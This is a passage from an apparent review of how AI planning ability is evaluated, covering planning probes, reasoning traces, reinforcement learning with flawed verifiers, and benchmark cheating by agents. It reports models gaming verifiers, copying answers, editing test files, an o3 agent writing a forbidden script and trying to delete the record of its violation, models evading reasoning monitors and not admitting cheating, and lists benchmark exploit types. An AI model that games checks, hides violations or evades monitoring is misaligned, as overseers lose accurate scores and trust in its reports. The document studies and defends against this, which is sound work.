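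Later studies of open models differ on how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers looked for forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line, and backward planning, in which it chooses the words in between to suit that rhyme. They changed both by steering, or adding a pattern to the model's activations.

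*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also used steering, on Qwen-3 models, and found forward planning in those with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Its evidence for backward planning was weak. The researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme while it wrote a line, then took the middle of that line and let the model finish it without steering. The model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so the middle of the line had done little to set up the new rhyme.

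Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared probes with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and is a gentler intervention than steering. In the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, probes could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and did so better in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The other models referred back to the rhyme word in the first line when producing the rhyme. One possible reason these results disagree with those from steering is that patching tests which information a model normally uses, while steering tests how it responds when researchers try to alter its behavior.

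The probe results in Ma and Rui's study are a reason for caution about claims of planning, because a model can hold information about its goal without using it. The rhyme studies also involve a task very different from PDDL problems. A couplet has one target word, and no earlier word can make the rhyme impossible, whereas a bad push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable. The rhyme studies show that some models represent a goal ahead of time, which a search procedure would need, but they don't show that the models search.

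### Written reasoning as evidence

A trace, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is much easier to read than activations. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. There are good reasons to doubt that traces are always faithful.

Most of a model's computation happens inside the network between one word and the next and never appears as text. In the rhyme experiments, the word "rabbit" shaped the line before the model had written that word. A planner could similarly settle on a remembered plan and then write a justification that looks like search. If a developer rewards a model only for valid final plans, nothing in the training pushes the trace to be accurate. The answer can also visibly contradict the trace, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and then listed moves that didn't follow it.

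However, the reasoning text does contribute to the model's performance. GPT-5.2 did far better on DeepPlanning with high reasoning than with none. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per word, so it probably has to write down intermediate results to follow a long chain of changes. This makes traces more informative on hard tasks than on easy ones, though some sentences may not contribute to the answer in the way they appear to.

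Traces are often most useful for finding mistakes. In one Logistics question from the study by Huang and colleagues, the model had to name an action that could never become possible, but it named a flight that was already possible. Its notes show that it had inferred which places were airports from the aeroplane's location instead of using the list in the task. The notes include a reminder to check for other airports, but the model never did.

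A tester who can edit the trace can check whether the model depends on it. In the three-block task, the tester could insert the false statement that B is clear at the start and let the model continue. If the model then tries to pick up B straight away, it was using its written record of the state. If it still unstacks A first, the plan came from somewhere else, perhaps the task description or memory.

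## Training experiments with flawed verifiers

How a model finds its plans depends partly on what its training rewarded. If a flawed program marked the answers during training, the model may have learned to exploit the flaw. A higher score may then mean only that the model has become better at passing the program's checks. Of the training experiments below, only the one by Belcamino and colleagues uses formal planning tasks. The others use logic puzzles, access rules, arithmetic and code.

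### How a program's verdicts train a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same task and a verifier, which is any procedure that decides whether an output is correct, gives each answer a reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become likelier. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives answer i the weight

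Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of answers. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

Nobody has to read the answers at any point. Whatever the verifier accepts becomes more common, whether or not it is right.

### A reward scheme for plans

Belcamino and colleagues used VAL's detailed reports to reward their small model, which wrote three plans for each task. The examples in this table come from the three-block task, where A starts on B and the goal is to have B on C.

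| Outcome | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 1 | The four-step plan |
| Executable plan that misses the goal | 0.1 | Pick up C, put down C |
| Violated precondition | −0.1 | Pick up B while A is on it |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 | Unreadable text |

The small reward for executable plans gives a model some credit for following the rules before it can reach goals. It also gives the model a safe alternative to attempting the goal, because picking up C and putting it down again always earns 0.1. Suppose a real attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise violates a precondition. Its average reward is p − 0.1(1 − p), which is more than 0.1 only if p is above 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. On tasks where p is lower, the model would earn more by not attempting the goal.

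The threshold depends on how attempts fail. If half the failures are executable plans that miss the goal, the threshold drops to 10%. If all of them are, a real attempt always has a higher expected reward than a harmless plan. GRPO compares plans within a group, so a harmless plan's weight also depends on the other plans' rewards. In a group with rewards of 1, 0.1 and −0.1, the harmless plan has a weight of −0.49, so training discourages it. In a group with rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, the two harmless plans each have a weight of +0.71. Training therefore encourages harmless plans mainly on tasks the model never solves.

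This is only an illustration, and Belcamino and colleagues report no such behaviour. In new domains their model did take legal actions that didn't reach the goal, but so did the versions trained without rewards from VAL, so the reward scheme can't be the cause. Parking would be the best domain in which to look for the effect, because most of the model's plans there were still invalid after training with VAL. Counting how many of the failed Parking plans were executable would show whether the model had learned to choose safe actions over trying to reach the goal.

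### Random errors and errors a model can learn

A verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or give a right answer no reward (a false rejection). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both errors as random noise. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the average reward is *a* for a wrong answer and 1 − *b* for a right one, a gap of 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 20%, the gap is 0.7, so training still favors right answers, but more weakly than with a perfect verifier.

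That argument assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the answer's content. If a plan checker accepts 2% of wrong plans at random, the model can't improve its odds by writing a different wrong plan. If the checker instead accepts 2% of wrong plans because it stops testing preconditions after step 100, the error rate is the same, but a model could learn to exploit it. The model could pick up block C and put it down 50 times, then move the blocks illegally, and every such plan would earn the full reward.

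Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly in mathematics and code, and found this difference. In one mathematics experiment, a model reached 72.0% after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without any flips. Egashira and colleagues made a verifier for arithmetic answers accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because solving the problem brought more reward.

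Random errors aren't always harmless. Gupta and Joshi also describe a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. Researchers disagree about which kind of random error does more harm. In a code experiment in the review, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections, but a paper by Arunkumar and colleagues, discussed below, reports that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found the opposite in school mathematics.

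For someone checking a developer's claim, false acceptances are the bigger concern because they raise the reported score. In another coding experiment in the review, leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2. If a developer reported the 8.4-point gain, almost all of it would reflect the model getting better at passing the leaky tests.

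### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found models exploiting a verifier that falsely accepts some answers to logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and says which of them go east. The prompt asks the model for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the answer gives every train the right direction, so a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" passes even though it contains no rule.

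To catch such lists, the researchers checked each answer a second time against the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed but their colours and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that names train 0 fails because train 0 no longer exists. The model doesn't have to answer again, and the tester doesn't need to see its reasoning.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the score each model would get in that group if the tester used only the usual verifier.

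| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts, of 250 | Score from the usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |

The flawed verifier would rank GPT-5 nano, the weakest of these models, first. It would also exaggerate the benefit of more reasoning, since part of GPT-5 mini's gain from low to high effort came from shortcuts.

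Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, and none of the models they class as trained in other ways took any. But two of the three OLMo models, which are open and trained with such rewards, also took none, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for almost three-quarters of all shortcuts. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

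Their training experiment is better evidence of a cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps each, one with the usual verifier and one with the renaming check. With the usual verifier, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward the model was training on kept rising, while the reward it would have earned under the renaming check levelled off. By the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the verifier.

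### Seven ways to degrade a verifier

In most training runs, nobody knows the true score of each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate it. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The model must explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true score rewards the model for naming the features that matter and penalises it for naming others.

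The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact verifier and against seven kinds of flawed verifier. The exact verifier also scored every output. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on 96 test cases from rule sets it never trained on. Where the table gives two scores for one setting, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | True score after training |
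|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model as judge | A language model picks out the named features | 0.865 |
| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | It can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | It misreads features at random | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | The same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | The same | 0.641 |
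| Decision only | It ignores the explanation | 0.714 |
| Recall only | It doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | It rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

Training with the last two verifiers led the model to pad its explanations, because naming nearly every feature is always enough to determine the decision. By the end of one sufficiency run, the model was naming eight features when three mattered. The verifier that checked only the decision gave almost every answer the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

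Heavy random noise (15% per feature, which affects about 80% of explanations) lowered the true score about as much as the sufficiency verifier did. But the noisy verifiers scored the trained model below its true score, so a developer relying on them would have understated its ability. The sufficiency verifier gave a score of 0.940 when the true score was 0.667, which would have led a developer to announce a large improvement when the model had got worse.

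The size of the loss did not replicate. In the original runs, the model trained with the sufficiency verifier lost 0.218 compared with exact training. In ten further runs, which used other software and included a second model, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three it was within two standard errors of zero. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

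Arunkumar and colleagues also propose checking a verifier before training. They write pairs of explanations whose true scores they know and count how often the verifier scores the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. The verifier that checks only the decision gets 50% of pairs wrong, the rate expected by chance, and the sufficiency verifier gets 21% wrong. A verifier missing the most important access rule makes the wrong decision on 10% of requests but ranks only 4% of pairs wrongly. Ranking errors are more informative than a plain error rate because GRPO learns from comparisons between answers. In both the original and the repeated runs, verifiers that scored answers too high did more damage per ranking error than those that scored them too low.

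### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when training makes a model worse while its reward improves. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is the share of answers the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). For example, if p, and with it the reward, rises from 50% to 70% while q rises from 20% to 50%, the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 35%.

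In general, correctness changes at the rate (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇, where the dots mean rates of change. The first term is the gain from more acceptances and the second is the loss from the shift towards hacks, so correctness falls whenever the second is larger.

The hacked share grows when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the average directions of parameter change that would make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. In a simulation, correctness improved when hacks started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

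Moya and colleagues also prove that no program can detect the problem from the training record alone. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the same verifier would produce the same record whether all the answers it accepted were correct or some were wrong. If the record also contains the answers, running those plans through a sound validator adds information about correctness that the training never used.

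The researchers call such extra checks audits and use the results to push the model away from hacks during training. They prove that this can lower the share of hacks and raise the share of correct answers if the audits cover the hacks the model produces and the push is strong enough.

One experiment used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that had to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer with the right ending. After training without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. After training with audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The experiment shows that a model can earn nearly full reward while getting almost every answer wrong. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers set up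 the task to make hacking likely and the model had already practised on examples of the hack.

### A verifier for assistant tasks

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a test from Meta in which agents carry out tasks such as booking a cab or rescheduling a meeting on a simulated phone. The test's verifier is designed for training as well as testing. It checks every action that changes something against a reference list. Details such as message IDs or email addresses in the address book must match exactly, a language model judges free text, and code checks the order and timing of the actions.

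On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were successes, and it accepted 95% of all successes. When a language model alone judged whole runs, only 53% of those it accepted were successes. Froger and colleagues also report "judge-hacking", in which agents get past the language-model judge, and they have added measures against it to their text checks.

The 99% figure applies to a fixed set of runs, but a model's submissions change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from stronger ones. A verifier that was accurate last year may therefore need retesting on answers from the newest model.

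### Checks for an outside tester

An outside tester usually can't see how a developer trained a model but can score the model's answers with a verifier the developer didn't use. If a new model gains 15 points on the developer's verifier and 3 on an independent one, most of the 15-point gain is probably specific to the developer's verifier.

Planning has an advantage here because a plan that passes a correct validator is valid, however the model learned to write it. The software around the validator is more likely to cause false acceptances than the validator itself. For example, some tasks in the pool used by Debnath and colleagues had goals that were already true at the start. A model trained on many such tasks could learn that an empty plan earns full reward. A second validator would accept those plans too, so the tester also needs to check the tasks.

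An overall score from an independent test can still fail to show that a model has learned a shortcut. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules from public sources. The model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest overall score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on exact rewards, though the differences were within the margin of error. Naming almost every feature happened to raise the score on those rules. The padding showed only in the separate figure for irrelevant features.

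A tester can also pose the tasks again in an equivalent form, but the renaming check used by Helff and colleagues needs adapting. A plan has to name particular blocks, so even a good plan fails if the tester renames the blocks only in the task. The tester can instead ask for a new plan for the renamed task, as in the obfuscation tests. It's also worth renaming the blocks in both the task and an existing plan, then running the verifier again. A correct verifier must return the same verdict, so any change reveals a fault in the verifier.

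Testers can also look for false acceptances directly by giving the verifier plans they know to be wrong. The three-block task is enough for a first test:

| Plan | Right verdict | Fault that a different verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up B, stack B on C | Invalid | The verifier doesn't test preconditions |
| Unstack A from B, pick up B, stack B on C | Invalid | It doesn't remove facts that an action makes false, such as "arm empty" |
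| The first three steps of the four-step plan | Invalid | It doesn't test the goal |
| The four-step plan, then unstack B from C | Invalid | It accepts a goal that was true only for a while |
| Pick up C, put down C, then the four-step plan | Valid | It compares plans with a reference plan |

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested small verifiers of mathematics, code and tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to other software. Versions with deliberate but realistic bugs accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 56% of the wrong programs and 87% of the wrong tool calls. Ray added checks one at a time to show which ones mattered. For tool calls, checking the tool's name reduced false acceptances from 437 of 500 to 374, checking the values passed to the tool reduced them to 187, and three further checks removed the rest. The final version may still have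 bugs, because the tests contained only the kinds of mistake Ray had thought of.

The last row of the table is meant to catch a verifier that rejects too much. In Ray's tests, an existing program for checking tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls. However, it could not parse any of them, so it might also have rejected correct calls in the same format.

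## Cheating found by outside evaluators

Models can exploit a flawed verifier during a test as well as during training. Agents have the most opportunity because they can read files, run programs and sometimes search the web. Since 2025, several outside evaluators have searched their own test records for this behaviour. Most of these tests involve software or computer security, but a planning test that gives an agent the same tools has similar weak points.

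### The evaluator's intent

NIST tests AI models through a centre called CAISI. NIST's *Background*, the first part of a 2025 series on what CAISI found, treats a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions didn't prohibit it and the model didn't understand that it was unwanted.

A tester might give an agent the three-block task but accidentally leave a reference plan in a folder the agent can read. An agent that copies the plan breaks no stated rule, but its success is no evidence that it can plan. Anyone who wants to rely on a model at work has reason to care whether it breaks stated rules, but what its score measures depends on whether it violated the evaluator's intent. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that respect the intent.

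Cheating in this sense is broader than reward hacking. The agent that copies the plan cheats, but it doesn't exploit the scoring procedure, which is supposed to accept a valid plan.

The same action can be cheating in one test and legitimate in another. GPT-6 Astra's maze solver was legitimate in ARC Prize's sandbox test but would be cheating in a test of unaided planning. An evaluator therefore needs to write down its intent before the test. Otherwise it could later dismiss any unwelcome success as cheating.

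Other evaluators use narrower definitions of cheating. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. The UK's AI Security Institute counts shortcuts that are out of scope or against the rules. Cheating rates from different evaluators are therefore not directly comparable.

### How often agents cheat

CAISI searched the logs of its earlier agent tests and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer somewhere it wasn't meant to look. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* gives these counts:

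| Test | Tasks | Successful cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (find a secret code by hacking) | 40 | GPT-5 looked up the answer online in 3 cases, o3 in 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fix bugs in real software) | 498 | o3 read a later version of the software in 2 cases; o4-mini passed the checks without a proper fix in 5 |
| CVE-Bench (exploit a specified security hole) | 15 | At least five models caused the required effect without using the specified hole |

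Removing o4-mini's successes on those 5 SWE-bench Verified tasks would hardly change its score, because they make up about 1% of the 498 tasks. But a single loophole can change a score on CVE-Bench by almost 7 points.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench code at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files in eight cases, but the edits had no effect because the scorer restores the originals before grading.

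Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every newer model it checked tried to cheat in some of its security tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitoring program may miss some attempts.

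More capable models don't necessarily cheat more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that training methods matter more. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who found more cheating among more capable models, but they had deliberately made the tasks impossible, so a model could pass only by cheating.

### The 50% time horizon

Cheating had little effect on most scores in the tests above. It had a far larger effect when METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks.

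METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed in half its attempts. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It uses estimates for the other tasks. The model attempts each task six times.

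METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h the model's time horizon, the curve can be written as

p(t) = σ(β log₂(h/t)),

where σ is the function used in item response theory and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with h = 4 hours and β = 1, it is 73% on two-hour tasks and 27% on eight-hour tasks.

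These are averages over tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks require planning, since an agent debugging a complex system has to decide what to try and in what order. They also require programming skill, technical knowledge and competent use of tools. An improvement in any of these abilities could lengthen an agent's time horizon, so the time horizon doesn't measure planning alone. It also varies widely between kinds of work. One of the measure's creators at METR reports, in a January 2026 note on its limits, that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight (METR, 2026).

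### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

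| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both are based on the same runs of the same model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

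Dropping the cheating runs biases the sample if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. For example, 20 runs on long tasks might include 6 honest successes, 4 honest failures and 10 runs with cheating. The success rate is then 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the cheating runs are dropped and 80% if cheating counts as success. If honest attempts would have succeeded in 2 of the 10 cheating runs, the true rate would be 8 out of 20, or 40%, so dropping those runs would overstate it by 20 points.

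More generally, let s be the share of all runs that are honest successes, c the share with cheating, and r the chance that an honest attempt would have succeeded in those cheating runs. The true success rate is s + cr, while dropping the cheating runs gives s/(1 − c). The two are equal only if r = s/(1 − c), meaning the model would have done as well without cheating on those runs as it did on the others. If it cheats mostly on runs it would otherwise fail, r is lower and dropping them overstates its success rate.

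Counting cheating as failure sets r to 0, and counting it as success sets r to 1. The true rate lies between the two results if the evaluator found all the cheating.

Dropping runs also removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. With so little data on long tasks, the curve's position there is mostly guesswork, which is why the interval is so wide.

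METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They depend heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, and two of them are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. Even the model's rank is uncertain, because at 11.3 hours it would be behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more, while at 270 hours it could be well ahead.

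Uncertainty also had causes other than cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but it is less independent than a measurement of METR's own would have been. (OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication.)

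The detected cheating rate may not apply elsewhere either, because METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence it. Five months later, METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

### A forbidden program for the Tower of Hanoi

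In 2025, the research group Palisade offered prizes for examples of AI agents acting against their users' intentions. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine winners. The top entry used a pure planning task, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs, which was presented to the agent as an attempt to check Apple's results.

The agent, based on OpenAI's o3, could run commands on a computer and submit up to 25 moves at a time to a game program. The instructions required it to work out all the moves itself and prohibited scripts. The agent wrote a script anyway, generated the full 255-move solution and tried to submit it. The game program detected the violation and invalidated the puzzle, and the agent then tried to delete the file that recorded this.

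The limits did not force the agent to cheat, since it had 20 steps and the 255 moves fit into 11 submissions. But the instructions told it to avoid overthinking, which may have made a shortcut more attractive.

VAL would have accepted the 255 moves because the solution was correct, even though the agent broke the rules in producing it. Several models began to fail at about eight discs in Apple's tests, so if the violation had gone unnoticed, the solution could have been mistaken for evidence against Apple's finding.

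The case shows this can happen, but not how often. Contributors could refine their entries until the agent misbehaved, and the organisers did not try other wordings. The organisers received 295 entries and gave prizes to the nine most compelling. A tester who wants to measure unaided planning can avoid the problem by giving the model no way to run programs.

### Benchmarks that reward no work

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that its "exploit agent" could cheat on eight well-known agent benchmarks by targeting the scoring instead of the tasks. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% or nearly 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on the assistant test GAIA and 73% on the desktop test OSWorld.

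The team followed this in May with a larger audit of ten benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent examines a benchmark's software, looks for flaws and builds a working exploit. It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. These are some of the main types, with examples of how they could occur in a planning test:

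| Weakness | Example in a planning test |
|---|---|
| The scorer is not isolated from the agent | The agent can change the task file that the validator reads |
| Answers are within reach | A reference plan is stored on the agent's machine |
| The scorer trusts the agent's output | The scorer accepts the agent's report that its plan is valid |
| The scoring rule is too weak | The scorer looks for the right last step without running the plan |

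Poor isolation and misplaced trust in the agent's output each contributed to the main exploit on four of the ten benchmarks. A single such flaw often affected every task, while most other flaws affected only one task.

The audits show that high scores were possible without doing the work, but not that any published score was obtained that way. BenchJack could study the benchmark's code and was instructed to find exploits, whereas a model in an ordinary test is given a task and may never look for a flaw. Based on CAISI's logs, successful cheating appears to have been rare on most of its benchmarks, at least for models from 2025.

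Direct evidence undermines a few published results. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the software's history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

Cheating is most likely to affect a ranking when the lead is small. OpenAI announced a score of 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 88.0% for GPT-5.5. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that OpenAI has acknowledged in its documentation cases of the model cheating on tasks. The version of Terminal-Bench that Wang and colleagues audited has 89 tasks. On a test of that size, 0.8 points is less than one task, so a single undetected case of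 cheating could account for the lead, though nobody has shown that it did.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Isolating the scorer from the agent is the most reliable defense against cheating, and it is easy in formal planning. The agent sends its plan as text to a separate machine, where VAL checks it against untouched copies of the domain and task files. If the agent acts step by step, the simulator can log the actions outside the agent's environment, and VAL can check the log afterwards. The scorer must treat everything the agent sends as data and never run it.

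Fixing individual flaws is less effective if the basic design is weak. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark, which stopped almost all the original exploits. When they ran BenchJack again, it found new ones, and the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, though those two may still have exploits that BenchJack didn't find.

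Isolation also can't prevent an agent from copying a plan or generating it with a forbidden program. Limits on tools can help. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI now runs coding tests offline and, in security tests, allows only software installation and approved sites. But an agent without web access may do worse than it would in real use. If a developer's claim is about a product that searches the web, the tester may have to leave search on and check how the agent used it.

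CAISI also found faults in its own instructions. It had never prohibited models from looking up Cybench answers, and its CVE-Bench rules were so broad that they ruled out research it considered legitimate. Clearer rules make results easier to interpret, but the Tower of Hanoi case shows that a tester also has to enforce them.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what an agent did and often some of its written reasoning. CAISI has too many transcripts for people to read in full, so it uses language models to search them. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving several reviewer models the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution. Each model rates, from 1 to 10, its confidence that cheating occurred, and an average of at least 5 counts as a detection. People then confirm the successful cases. Including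 the intended solution made the reviewers considerably more reliable, and for a planning test a classical planner can often supply that solution.

Undetected cheating remains a problem. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating runs and flags no honest ones, a detected rate of 14% means a true rate of 17.5%. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, but the reviewers may have missed some.

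Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often their written reasoning didn't mention it either. Cheating may be harder to detect in newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to documentation quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

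A low cheating rate is therefore ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in an OpenAI test, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may cheat less, but the figure comes from its developer, and METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

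### Do-nothing agents and impossible tasks

An agent that does nothing should score zero on tasks that require action, and an evaluator can check this by running one before testing any model. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that a do-nothing agent beat one of OpenAI's reasoning models on TAU-bench, a customer-service test. In some of the tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the rules don't allow, so the right outcome is no change.

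Planning tests have the same weakness if a goal is already true at the start. Unsolvable tasks can also inflate scores. In the study that hid a formal model behind plain language, 10 of the 50 tasks were unsolvable, so a program that always answered "unsolvable" would have scored 20%. The study avoided this problem by reporting results for solvable and unsolvable tasks separately.

Impossible tasks can also expose cheating. If a search program has proved that a task has no valid plan, any reported success must come from cheating or a fault in the test. An agent that passes this check may still cheat on solvable tasks, and testing with a do-nothing agent reveals only flaws that reward doing nothing.

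### Publishing every treatment

Where cheating remains possible, evaluators can publish a score for each way of counting it, as METR did. Suppose a model honestly produces valid plans on 220 of 360 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails the other 120. It scores 61.1% if cheating counts as failure, 64.7% if the tester drops the 20 tasks and 66.7% if cheating counts as success. A competitor that solved 230 tasks without cheating would score 63.9%, so it would rank first only if cheating counts as failure. A developer that publishes only one of the three figures needs to state how it counted cheating and how many runs that affected.

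## What access outside evaluators receive

An evaluator has to read what an agent did to count how often it cheats, and the developer decides how much outsiders can read. Anyone with an account can send new tasks to a released model and run VAL on the plans. Evaluators need further access from the developer to find out whether a hidden tool produced those plans or whether the tasks were in the training data.

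### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for outside tests of abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, with each level adding to the one before. The last column shows how the levels apply to planning.

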